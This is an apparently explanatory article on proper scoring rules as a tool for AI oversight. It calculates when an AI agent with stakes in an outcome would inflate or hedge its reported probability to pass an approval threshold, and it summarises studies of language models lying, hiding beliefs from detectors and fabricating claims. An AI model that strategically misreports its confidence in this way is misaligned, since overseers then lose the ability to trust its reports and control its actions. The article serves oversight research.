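# Why bounded scoring incentives cannot bind an AI agent with stakes in the outcome

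## Paying for honest probabilities, and the assumption that the agent has nothing else at stake

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster based on the probability they stated and whether the event then happened. It is designed so that forecasters maximize their expected payment by stating the probability they actually believe. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known of these rules in 1950, for weather forecasts, and the statistician I. J. Good published another, the logarithmic rule, in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), work in the 1970s turned such formulas into a general method for assessing probability forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. AI developers now use proper scoring rules too. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training language models to forecast events, uses them to grade the forecasts and to supply the training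 signal.

Proper scores are also of interest for overseeing AI systems, because people who let an AI agent act for them would often like to know how likely it thinks its plan is to work. A proper score could elicit an honest answer, but it guarantees one only if the forecaster cares about the score and about nothing else that the forecast or the event can affect. An AI agent with goals of its own may not meet that condition.

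### How the score rewards honesty

An agent reports the probability of an event to a principal, who asks for the report, pays for it and may act on it. The agent believes the event has probability p and reports probability r. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the agent an amount that depends on r and the outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A payment rule is proper if, whatever the agent believes, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. The expected payment is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

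Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, in a form that pays between 0 and 1, is

1 − (x − r)².

The logarithmic score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. It is never positive, so a principal who wants to pay the agent and not fine it adds a fixed sum, which leaves the agent's best report where it was. (Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the penalty and also leaves the best report alone.)

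Suppose an agent wants to install a software update, and the principal asks how likely the update is to run without a fault. The agent believes the probability is 0.4, but it could report 0.7 instead.

| Rule | Report | Score if the update works | Score if it fails | Expected score at belief 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Brier | 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.51 | −0.67 |
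| Logarithmic | 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.87 |

Under the Brier score, the inflated report scores 0.27 more than the honest one if the update works and 0.33 less if it fails. The agent thinks failure is more likely, so it expects to lose 0.09 on average by inflating. Any report r that differs from the agent's belief p lowers its expected score, because the slope of the expected score as r rises is 2(p − r), which means that moving r closer to p always raises the score the agent expects.

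The squaring matters because a simpler rule can reward a false report. Suppose the principal paid r if the update works and 1 − r if it fails. An agent with a belief of 0.4 would then have an expected payment of 0.6 − 0.2r, and would do best to report zero. A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. If the principal pays one unit whenever the outcome the agent called more likely occurs, every report below 0.5 gives this agent the same expected payment of 0.6, so it has no reason to report 0.4 rather than 0.1.

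### Why pay for a belief

The simplest way to learn what an agent believes is to ask it and accept the answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested how well this works for language models. On diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, they asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to choose an action. If the stated probability had reflected everything the model knew about the diagnosis, also knowing its chosen action would not have helped predict the diagnosis, but it did. The difference was small for the strongest models, and the test cannot distinguish concealment from difficulty expressing a belief as a number. It does show that a stated probability can differ from the belief behind a decision.

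Reading the belief from the model's internals would settle the matter, if anyone could do it reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors. Two were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The third used the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, and the fourth was a second model that read the first one's written reasoning. When a prompt told the models to lie, the first three detectors did well, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide a belief, the same three scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving conclude that present detectors cannot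 support confident claims about what a model believes.

The remaining option is to train the agent to be honest, but a theorem limits what training can guarantee. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider developers who reward an agent for answers they judge to be correct. The agent might learn to say what it believes or what the developers would mark as correct, and both habits earn the same reward as long as the developers make no mistakes. The agent's answers would differ only later, on questions the developers get wrong, such as whether a piece of code is sound when its flaw is too subtle for the human reviewer to notice. The theorem shows that no training method based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the developers marked every training answer correctly. It does not estimate how often such training goes wrong.

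With a proper score, the principal needs much less information, only the probability the agent stated and, later, the outcome. The principal does not need to see inside the agent or have an opinion on the question. This makes proper scores appealing for AI governance, the motivating application of *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026), in which the principal must control an AI system's incentives without access to its prior beliefs. But the method works only if the outcome comes to light. If nobody will ever find out whether the code has a flaw, the principal cannot score the agent's report and again faces the problem that Friedl and colleagues describe.

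It also assumes that the agent wants the score. Experimenters who pay people can assume that people prefer more money to less, but as Yamin and colleagues point out, a similar assumption is hard to justify for a language model. Even if the agent does value the score, which is the case most favourable to the principal, outside stakes still cause a problem.

### Honest, accurate and calibrated

A report is honest if it equals the agent's belief, even if that belief is badly wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked language models about a fact in neutral terms and took the answer as the model's belief, then put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. A statement that contradicted the neutral answer counted as a lie, and a neutral answer that contradicted the facts counted as an inaccuracy.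 Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are old by now, and the correlations may not hold for their successors, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy does not depend on them. The method is weaker for agents with stakes in the outcome, because the "belief" is itself only a report, made when nobody was applying pressure, and an agent with its own reasons to shade the truth could shade that report too.

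A dishonest probability is harder to detect than a false statement of plain fact. Anyone can look up an agent's claim that the capital of France is Lyon. But if the agent says an update has a 0.7 chance of working and it works, that outcome fits a belief of 0.4 nearly as well as a belief of 0.7.

A long record of forecasts is of limited help because "calibrated" has two senses. Gneiting and Raftery use the statistical sense, in which a set of forecasts agrees with what happened. For example, it rained on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecaster said 30 percent. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) calls a single report calibrated when it equals the agent's own probability given what the agent knows.

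From here on, "miscalibration" means a gap between what an agent reports and what it believes. Lovén and Tarkoma use this sense, and it is the one that matters for an agent that may be shading its reports. It differs from the statistical sense, which compares reports with how often the event happens. If it rains in a town on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning will, over the years, be perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense. But on a morning when the radar shows a storm an hour away, the forecaster believes 0.95, and saying 0.3 is a misreport. A forecaster with poor judgement can also say 0.9, mean it, and see rain only half the time, which is statistical miscalibration without any misreporting.

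### The no-stake condition

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) examines what happens to an expert's stated probability when the expert has other interests in the event. Under its no-stakes condition, the expert neither gains nor loses by the event happening, apart from the payment for the forecast. The condition has to be wider for agents whose reports guide decisions. It must assume that, apart from the score, nothing the agent values depends on the event or on the agent's report.

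The 1988 analysis also found that scoring rules depend on a second assumption to reward honesty, namely that the agent values every extra unit of payment equally. An agent that values the tenth unit less than the first may distort its report even with no outside stake, although the distortion disappears as the payments shrink towards zero. If the principal knows exactly how the agent values money, it can correct for this with the method described in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which is to choose payments whose value to the agent, rather than their face value, follows a proper score.

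The no-stake condition can fail in three ways, and they call for different treatment.

The agent's welfare may depend on the event. A farmer who forecasts a drought will be poorer if it comes, whatever probability he reported. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied this case in theory and by experiment, with people who had a financial stake in the event they were predicting. The farmer's report does not change the weather, so his loss from a drought is the same under every report. If each unit of score is worth the same to him in a wet year as in a dry one, honesty is still best. If a unit is worth more in the dry year, he has a reason to misreport, because the score can then serve as insurance.

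An agent may care which decision its report brings about. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a small-town mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Because the forecast affects the mayor's choice, even a forecaster who values every unit of money equally has a motive to overstate the chance of rain. The same problem can arise in AI oversight. Lovén and Tarkoma study an arrangement in which an agent states its confidence that an action will succeed, a proper scoring rule rewards it for accuracy, and an approval rule uses the same number to determine whether it may act.

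Or the agent may care how much the principal will trust it later. Suppose it wants the principal to believe it on one question next year. A good record will help, so for now this stake and the score both push the agent towards honesty. Until then, its reports may be identical to those of an agent that cares only about the score. If so, the principal cannot tell from the reports which kind of agent it has.

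### What it would take to bind the agent

In the software update example, suppose the principal approves the update if the agent reports at least 0.7. An agent that reports 0.7 when it believes 0.4 loses an expected 0.09 units of Brier score. If approval is worth more to it than that, it does better to report 0.7. More generally, a finite score can impose only a finite loss for a misreport, so an agent that stands to gain more than that loss by misreporting does best to misreport.

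The logarithmic score is only a partial exception. It has no lower bound, so an agent that reports 0 for an event it thinks possible faces an infinite expected loss. But agents rarely need to claim certainty to get the outcome they want. An agent that believes the probability is 0.4 and reports 0.7 lowers its expected logarithmic score by about 0.19 units, which is also a finite loss.

Incentives bind an agent, in the sense used here, if they make honesty its best choice whatever else it wants. This standard is stricter than the usual one in the theory of incentives. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, for example, seeks rules under which honesty is optimal for every type of agent, but its types differ in the information they hold. Binding incentives must also work for agents with different goals.

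A score that fails this standard can still make some agents report honestly. If the principal multiplies every payment by a thousand, the same misreport costs the agent 90 units, so an agent that values approval at 50 will now tell the truth, but one that values it at 100 will still misreport.

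## What a misreport costs and when another goal outweighs it

Whether the agent with the software update tells the truth depends on how much it cares about its score and how much it cares about approval. To compare the two, treat the agent as maximizing a single sum:

β × (expected score) + γ × h(r).

The accuracy weight β is what one unit of score is worth to the agent. The function h(r) measures what the report r brings the agent apart from the score, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the full benefit), and the stake γ is what the full benefit is worth to it. If the principal approves every update with a report of at least 0.7, then h is 0 below 0.7 and 1 at 0.7 or above. Boutilier introduced this kind of objective, which combines the score with other benefits, and Lovén and Tarkoma adopt it. Doubling both β and γ does not change the best report, so only the ratio γ/β affects which report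 is best. An agent with γ/β = 0.09 would give up at most 0.09 units of score to get approval.

### Reading the cost off a curve

Let G(p) be the score that an agent with belief p expects if it reports honestly. For the Brier score in the form 1 − (x − r)², G(p) = 1 − p + p². This is lowest at p = 1/2, because an agent that is nearly sure of the outcome expects a higher score than one that thinks both outcomes are equally likely.

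Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows how to find the cost of a lie from this curve. Draw the straight line that touches the curve at the report r. Its height at the right-hand end, where the probability is 1, is the score the agent gets if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end is the score if it does not. For a report of 0.7 the line ends at 0.91 and 0.51. An agent that believes 0.4 averages those two scores with weights 0.4 and 0.6, which gives the height of the line above 0.4, namely 0.67. With an honest report it would have been on the curve itself, at 0.76. The vertical gap between the curve and the line is what the agent expects to lose:

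D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. Since the curve bends upwards, every such line lies below it except at the point of contact, so any report other than the belief has a positive cost. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that every strictly proper score comes from a curve of this kind, so the formula covers all of them.

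For the Brier score the gap is (r − p)². For the logarithmic score it is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) illustrates the gap with a report of 0.4 from an expert who believes 0.7. Under the Brier score this lie costs the same as reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.4, but under the logarithmic score it costs 0.18 instead of 0.19, because in general the divergence changes when belief and report swap places.

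*Learning Against Nature* (2026) uses a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that helps explain why a misreport lowers an agent's expected score. A proper score is equivalent to a large collection of small bets, such as investing or treating a patient, each worth taking only above some break-even probability. An agent that reports 0.7 accepts every bet with a break-even probability up to 0.7. If it believes 0.4, it expects to lose on all the bets between 0.4 and 0.7, and to lose more on those further above 0.4. The curvature of G gives the weight of the bets at each probability. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the logarithmic score puts far more weight near 0 and 1.

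A small misreport therefore lowers the agent's expected score only slightly, because the agent accepts only a few bets it should have refused, and those few are almost fair.

### Smooth influence: any stake moves the report

In one case, the agent's gain rises steadily with its report, so that h(r) = r. This could happen if the principal approves the update with probability r, or gives the agent a share of a budget in proportion to its report. The same function applies if the agent considers every approval threshold equally likely, since a report of r then has a chance r of passing.

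Under the Brier score, exaggerating by an amount d gains the agent γd and costs it βd². With γ/β = 0.09, an exaggeration of 0.01 brings in the equivalent of 0.0009 units of score and costs 0.0001. The gain exceeds the cost for every d below γ/β, and the difference is largest halfway there, so the best report is

r = p + γ/(2β).

This agent adds 0.045 to whatever it believes, up to a maximum of 1. If the stake were a thousand times smaller, it would still exaggerate by 0.000045. A principal who knew the ratio could recover the agent's belief from any report below 1 by subtracting the same constant, but the agent still would not be reporting its belief.

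The same thing happens with other scores and other kinds of influence. At the honest report, the expected score is at the top of a smooth hill, where the ground is level and a short step in either direction loses almost nothing. If h has any slope at that point, a short step uphill in h gains more than it loses in score. Lovén and Tarkoma derive the size of the step for small stakes. For a yes-or-no event and a belief strictly between 0 and 1, their formula becomes

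r ≈ p + (γ/β) × h′(p)/G″(p),

where h′(p) is the rate at which the benefit rises with the report, measured at the honest report, and G″(p) is the curvature of G. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, which gives back the shift of γ/(2β). The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), so its shift depends on the belief. With h(r) = r and γ/β = 0.09, it is about 0.022 at a belief of 0.4 and about 0.0009 at a belief of 0.01, where the Brier shift is still 0.045. A more sharply curved score holds the agent closer to the truth, but no finite curvature brings the shift to zero.

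The score that the agent gives up is approximately

(γ/β)² × h′(p)²/(2G″(p)).

The penalty for misreporting shrinks with the square of the agent's stake in the outcome, so an agent with a small stake can distort its reports while losing almost nothing in score. These distortions are also hard to detect. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the number of outcomes an overseer needs to notice an exaggeration of size Δ grows as 1/Δ², so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed.

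A penalty proportional to the distance between report and belief could deter even small lies. Under a penalty of β|r − p|, an agent that gained less than β for each unit by which it raised its report would report exactly p. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a penalty of this shape and point out that it does not come from any curve G. But the principal never observes p. It observes only the outcome x, and penalizing |x − r| instead produces the improper rule from the previous section, under which an agent that believed 0.4 did best to report zero.

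### A threshold: a band of beliefs goes wrong

With an approval threshold, the small-stake formula is of little use, because h is flat on both sides of the threshold. A slight exaggeration usually gains the agent nothing, so the agent should either report honestly or exaggerate enough to reach the threshold.

When an agent's belief p is below the threshold t, the passing report that lowers its expected score least is t itself. Under the Brier score, the agent loses β(t − p)² by reporting t and gains γ by passing, so it lies whenever its belief is less than √(γ/β) below the threshold. If γ/β = 0.09, that distance is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent therefore reports 0.7 for every belief between 0.4 and 0.7, and reports any lower or higher belief honestly. At exactly 0.4, it is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly.

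Because of the square root, small stakes do more damage than one might expect.

| Stake relative to accuracy weight (γ/β) | Width of the band | Beliefs reported as 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.69 to 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Above 0.49 | 0.7 | Everything below 0.7 |

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, so an agent in the second row values approval at a hundredth of the score's range. But it will exaggerate by up to ten percentage points.

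Comparing the gain from a misreport with the score it loses also works for the logarithmic score. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) studies a prediction market, in which traders move a published probability and receive a logarithmic score for the change. In its example, a drug company trades on how bad the flu season will be, and a health agency uses the final probability to decide how many vaccines to buy. If the company has evidence of a mild season, it can trade as though it had evidence of a bad one. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading breaks down if the extra profit the company expects from being believed exceeds the expected score it loses by pretending, which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the software example, with a threshold of 0.7 and γ/β = 0.09, misreporting is worthwhile under the logarithmic score for beliefs between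 about 0.5 and 0.7. This band is narrower than the Brier band, but the two scores are in different units, so comparing the widths tells us little about which rule is better.

An argument from Boutilier also shows that the damage is limited. Since h runs from 0 to 1, a lie can gain the agent at most γ, so the agent never accepts a loss above γ to tell one. Under the Brier score, the report therefore differs from the belief by at most √(γ/β), whatever the shape of h. When γ/β = 0.09, this limit is 0.3, and a threshold can produce a misreport that large. Because the misreport is predictable, a principal who knows the ratio can either choose the approval rule with the exaggeration in mind, as Lovén and Tarkoma do, or subtract the value of approval from the payment, as Boutilier does.

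### Which is fixed first, the score or the stake?

Whether a finite score can keep an agent honest depends on whether the principal sets the score before or after learning how large the stake can be.

Once the principal has fixed a bounded score and its scale β, a large enough stake will outweigh the expected penalty for any lie. Under the Brier score, the largest expected penalty is β, for claiming certainty of something the agent thinks impossible. Raising a report to a threshold of 0.7 lowers the expected score by at most 0.49β, so any agent with a stake above 0.49β in reaching that threshold will claim at least 0.7 whatever it believes.

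A principal who knows an upper limit on γ before setting the payments can do much better. Under the Brier score, an agent whose belief is at least ε below the threshold gains nothing by misreporting if β is at least γ/ε². (At exactly γ/ε², an agent exactly ε below is indifferent.) Preventing misreports from agents whose beliefs are 0.1 or more below the threshold takes a β of 100γ, and extending this to beliefs 0.01 or more below takes 10,000γ. These multiples are large but finite, and the payments may be affordable if the agent's stake is small.

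Even if the principal knows γ exactly, no finite β makes honesty the agent's best choice at every belief. An agent whose belief is below the threshold by half of √(γ/β) will still lie. The same problem arises under any proper score with finite payments for reporting the threshold. If two agents with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6999 both report 0.7, they face the same two possible payments and weight them almost identically, so they expect almost the same score. As a belief approaches the threshold, the expected score lost by reporting the threshold instead falls to zero, while the reward for passing stays at γ.

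The multiples depend on the score. Boutilier suggests concentrating the penalties near the points where the principal's decision changes, since a misreport anywhere else changes no decision. In the software example, the principal could keep the Brier score and add a side bet for any agent that reports 0.7 or more. The agent wins 0.3 units if the update works and loses 0.7 if it fails. The bet's expected value is zero at a belief of 0.7, positive above it and negative below it, so the combined payment is still strictly proper. An agent whose belief is d below the threshold now expects to lose d + d² by reporting 0.7. With γ/β = 0.09, the band shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.08, whereas doubling the Brier payments would narrow it only to 0.21. The β needed to protect beliefs 0.01 or more below the threshold falls from 10,000γ to about 100γ, but beliefs very close to the threshold remain unprotected.

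The remaining gap often matters little if the threshold is also the principal's break-even probability. An update whose chance of working is just under 0.7 is then almost worth approving, so the principal loses little by approving it by mistake. But the loss grows with the importance of the decision. Suppose a working update is worth 1,000 units more to the principal than a failed one. If the agent's belief is 0.01 below the threshold, the principal loses 10 units on average by wrongly approving the update. To keep that loss below 1 unit, the principal has to prevent misreports at beliefs 0.001 or more below the threshold, which requires a β of 1,000,000γ with the plain Brier score. A decision ten times as important needs a β a hundred times as large for the same tolerated loss.

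The principal also has limited control over β. It can multiply the payments, but β measures how much the agent values them. If that value levels off as the payments grow, further increases eventually add nothing to what the agent loses by lying, and a sufficiently large stake in the outcome will again outweigh the score.

### The logarithmic score has no ceiling, but every useful lie has a price

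The logarithmic score seems to put no limit on the penalty for misreporting, because a report that is certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty. The score losses below are for an agent that believes the probability is 0.4.

| Report | Cost under the Brier score | Cost under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 2.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
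| 0.999999 | 0.36 | 7.62 |
| 1 | 0.36 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, the loss from misreporting grows without limit, but slowly. Each extra nine in the report adds about 1.4 units, so this agent loses less than 8 units by claiming that the chance of failure is one in a million. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the report rises from the belief towards 1, the loss takes every value from zero upwards. So for any finite stake, there is a highest report the agent would be willing to make, and it is always below 1.

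A principal who approves at a threshold below 1 gets no benefit from the infinite penalty. Even an agent that thinks success is impossible can report the threshold t for a penalty of −ln(1 − t) units, which is 1.2 for a threshold of 0.7 and 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99. A large enough stake outweighs either. If the principal required a report of exactly 1, no finite stake would lead a doubtful agent to give it, but the principal would also reject an honest agent that was 99.9 percent sure.

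In practice, a principal that cannot collect unlimited fines has to cap the penalty, which makes the logarithmic score bounded like the others.

### What if the report seldom sways anything?

The stake in these calculations should count only the difference the report makes. If the principal would have approved the update anyway, the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. If the principal bases its decision on the report only one time in a hundred, the effective stake is γ/100. For an agent with γ/β = 0.09, this narrows the band from 0.3 to 0.03. The square root is again a disadvantage for the principal, because cutting the agent's influence by a factor of 100 cuts the largest lie by only a factor of 10.

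*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) has a related result for forecasts that can change the events they predict. In its simplified prediction market, each trader submits one forecast, and the market's forecast is a weighted average of them. A trader with little weight can barely move the average, so its score depends mostly on its accuracy. If every trader has little weight, the market's forecast ends up close to one that remains correct after people have reacted to it. A trader with a very large weight may score better with a wrong forecast. These traders care only about their scores, unlike the agent with the update, but in both cases having less influence weakens the incentive to misreport.

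An agent's incentive to lie depends on its own estimate of its influence, so an agent that wrongly thinks its report will be decisive has as much reason to lie as one whose report is. Boutilier observes that an expert that does not know the principal's decision rule generally has less to gain from misreporting, but may still lie if it is confident enough about where the threshold is.

The score lost by lying must also be discounted for the chance that the principal never discovers the outcome. If the principal discovers it only half the time, and gives no score otherwise, the agent expects to lose half as much from any misreport. With γ/β = 0.09, the band then widens from 0.3 to about 0.42.

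### Does the agent trade honesty against other things at all?

Adding β times a score to γ times a benefit assumes that the agent will exchange one for the other at some rate, which it may not. Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* considers a manipulator that wants to push the market's probability as high as possible and doesn't care about profit or loss in the market. For this agent β is zero, so the principal cannot influence it by multiplying the payments. Huang and Shoham instead propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price, which restricts the manipulator's influence without changing its motives.

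Conversely, an agent could rank honesty above everything else. It would then report 0.4 when it believes 0.4, however much it wants the update approved. The formulas for γ/β do not apply to such an agent, because it would not trade any honesty for approval.

Experiments suggest that language models neither trade honesty for money at a fixed rate nor follow an absolute rule of honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty would lose them something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will lose you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time, and the probability of honesty tended to fall as the loss grew. An agent that weighs honesty against money would be expected to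 behave this way. But rewording a dilemma without changing its meaning made a substantial share of the dishonest answers honest, while few honest answers changed. An agent with a stable exchange rate would not be so sensitive to phrasing. The money was also imaginary, and the models were choosing between two actions, not reporting probabilities for a score, so the results cannot be used to estimate γ/β.

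Warning a model about a penalty may reduce misreporting in some cases where asking for honesty does not. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had language models play merchants under competitive pressure and compared their claims about each item with its true attributes. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals made little difference to how often the merchants fabricated. Only a warning that described the penalty to their reputation had a substantial effect, and only on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Their fabrication rates under pressure to win fell, but only to 48 and 43 percent. With the same warning, the Gemma and Llama models still fabricated 81 and 72 percent of the time.

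Training can also change how a model responds to the same incentive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents. The researchers first checked that a model knew what a customer was entitled to, then gave it an incentive to deny the entitlement. The rate of false claims varied widely between model families, and fine-tuning aimed at honesty reduced it. In this report's terms, the fine-tuning changed what the model was disposed to do without changing the penalty for lying. If training ever produced an agent that always put honesty first, its reports would be just as honest without a score.

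## Hedging: misreporting to insure against the outcome

The agent with the software update exaggerates because a high report can get the update approved. The farmer's drought forecast affects only his own payment, but he may still overstate the chance of drought, which economists call hedging, because a higher report pays him more in a dry year, when he needs the money most.

Suppose an agent has other wealth W1 if the event happens and W0 if it does not, and a report of r earns it a score of S1 or S0 in those two cases. The agent's utility u(w) is the value it places on a total wealth of w, and u′(w) is the value of one more unit. The agent chooses r to maximize

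p u(W1 + S1) + (1 − p) u(W0 + S0).

A slightly higher report raises S1 and lowers S0. Under the Brier score, S1 rises at the rate 2(1 − r) and S0 falls at the rate 2r, and under every smooth proper score the two rates stand in the same proportion, (1 − r) to r. At the best report, the expected gain from going a little higher exactly balances the expected loss:

p(1 − r) u′(W1 + S1) = (1 − p) r u′(W0 + S0).

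Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(W1 + S1)/u′(W0 + S0)].

The reported odds equal the believed odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two states. A risk-neutral agent values every unit of money equally, so u′ is constant and this relative value is 1. Such an agent therefore reports honestly if its report influences nothing, however much it stands to gain or lose from the event.

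A risk-averse agent values an extra unit less the more it already has. Suppose the farmer will have 200 units of wealth if it rains and 100 if it does not, and thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. If his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, an extra unit is worth 1/200 to him in a wet year and 1/100 in a dry one. When the score is small compared with his wealth, he reports half the odds of rain that he believes, which is a 1/3 chance.

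With a Brier score that pays at most one unit, an honest report of 0.5 would earn him 0.75 units whether or not it rains. If he reports 1/3 instead, he earns 0.56 units if it rains and 0.89 if it does not. His average payment falls by about 0.03, but he receives more of it in the dry year, when each unit is worth twice as much to him.

The farmer wants rain and understates its chance. If an AI agent has the same kind of utility and would benefit from its update working, it would also understate the chance of success, whereas it would overstate that chance to win approval.

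### Small payments leave the stake in place

The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that the curvature of an expert's utility could be ignored in practice if the payments were small, because utility is almost linear over small changes in wealth. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the expert's wealth apart from the payments must also be independent of the event. The farmer's wealth depends on the event, so as the score shrinks towards zero, his report approaches 1/3 instead of 0.5.

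In the 1988 analysis that set out the no-stakes condition, Kadane and colleagues compared scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability. In the lottery method, the expert names the known chance of winning a prize that he finds as attractive as winning the same prize if the event happens. In the promissory note method, he prices a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

| Procedure | Every unit of money worth the same | Curved utility, no outside stake | Curved utility and an outside stake |
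|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Gives the belief | Gives the belief | Can be wrong |
| Scoring rule | Gives the belief | Approaches the belief as payments shrink | Can be wrong |
| Promissory note | Gives the belief | Approaches the belief as payments shrink | Can be wrong |

Kadane and colleagues obtained particularly extreme results for an expert in a market at equilibrium. The hedging formula suggests why a market makes matters worse. Suppose an agent can bet as much as it likes on the event, winning k units for each unit staked. A risk-averse agent will keep adding to its bet until one more unit is no longer worth the risk, which happens when

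p k u′(W1 + S1) = (1 − p) u′(W0 + S0).

Putting this into the formula gives r = 1/(1 + k). The agent then reports the break-even probability of the bet, whatever it believes. If bets pay even money, an agent that believes the probability is 0.6 and one that believes it is 0.7 may both report 0.5 and differ only in how much they bet. Armantier and Treich prove a version of this for an agent with a limited sum to bet. Its report is the same for every belief at which it bets some but not all of that sum.

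### Why a larger score can replace one distortion with another

A score large enough to outweigh the agent's outside stake is itself a source of risk, because an honest report usually pays more in one state than in the other. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success and can earn up to 100 under the Brier score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 in either case, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer it.

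As the maximum payment for the score grows, the farmer worries less about the drought and more about the score. His best reports at different maximum payments, calculated from the hedging formula for a Brier score, are as follows.

| Belief | Very small payment | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | As the payment grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
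| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

When the farmer's belief is 0.5, a larger score moves his report closer to that belief, but only because the safe report is also the honest one. At a belief of 0.2, his report is too low when the payment is small and too high when it is large. At 0.8, his report never rises above about 0.70, however large the payment. Apart from beliefs of 0 and 1, he reports honestly only at the belief where his total wealth would be the same in both kinds of year. With a maximum payment of 1,000, that belief is 0.45.

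Armantier and Treich show that, even when the agent has no outside stake, the effect of higher pay depends on its relative risk aversion, which measures its reluctance to gamble a given fraction of its earnings. Higher pay pulls reports further towards 0.5 if relative risk aversion rises with earnings, brings them closer to the agent's belief if it falls, and leaves them unchanged if it is constant. A principal who does not know which case applies cannot tell whether to raise the payments or cut them.

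### An experiment with dice

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions in Burkina Faso in 2009 with 301 people, most of them university students. Each participant faced 30 events with true probabilities from 3 to 90 percent, such as two ten-sided dice forming a number between 1 and 25. For each event, they picked a row from a table of 149 pairs of payments, one payment if the event happened and the other if it didn't. The payments followed a quadratic (Brier) score, so picking a row amounted to reporting a probability.

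In the control treatment, participants could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, roughly $9, from the score. Six other treatments each changed one thing. The highest payment, 40,000 francs, was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary.

For each treatment, Armantier and Treich fitted a curve relating reports to true probabilities. For the simplest of the events, the table gives the point where the curve crosses the line of honest reports and the curve's slope there. Participants who always reported the true probability would produce a slope of 1.

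| Treatment | Change from the control | Crossing point | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| High pay | Score multiplied by ten | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Hypothetical pay | The high-pay table, but a flat fee of 3,000 francs | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Low stake | Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happened | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| High stake | Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happened | 0.39 | 0.52 |
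| Low hedging | 2,000 francs to bet on the event, doubled on a win | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| High hedging | 2,000 francs to bet on the event, quadrupled on a win | 0.40 | 0.50 |

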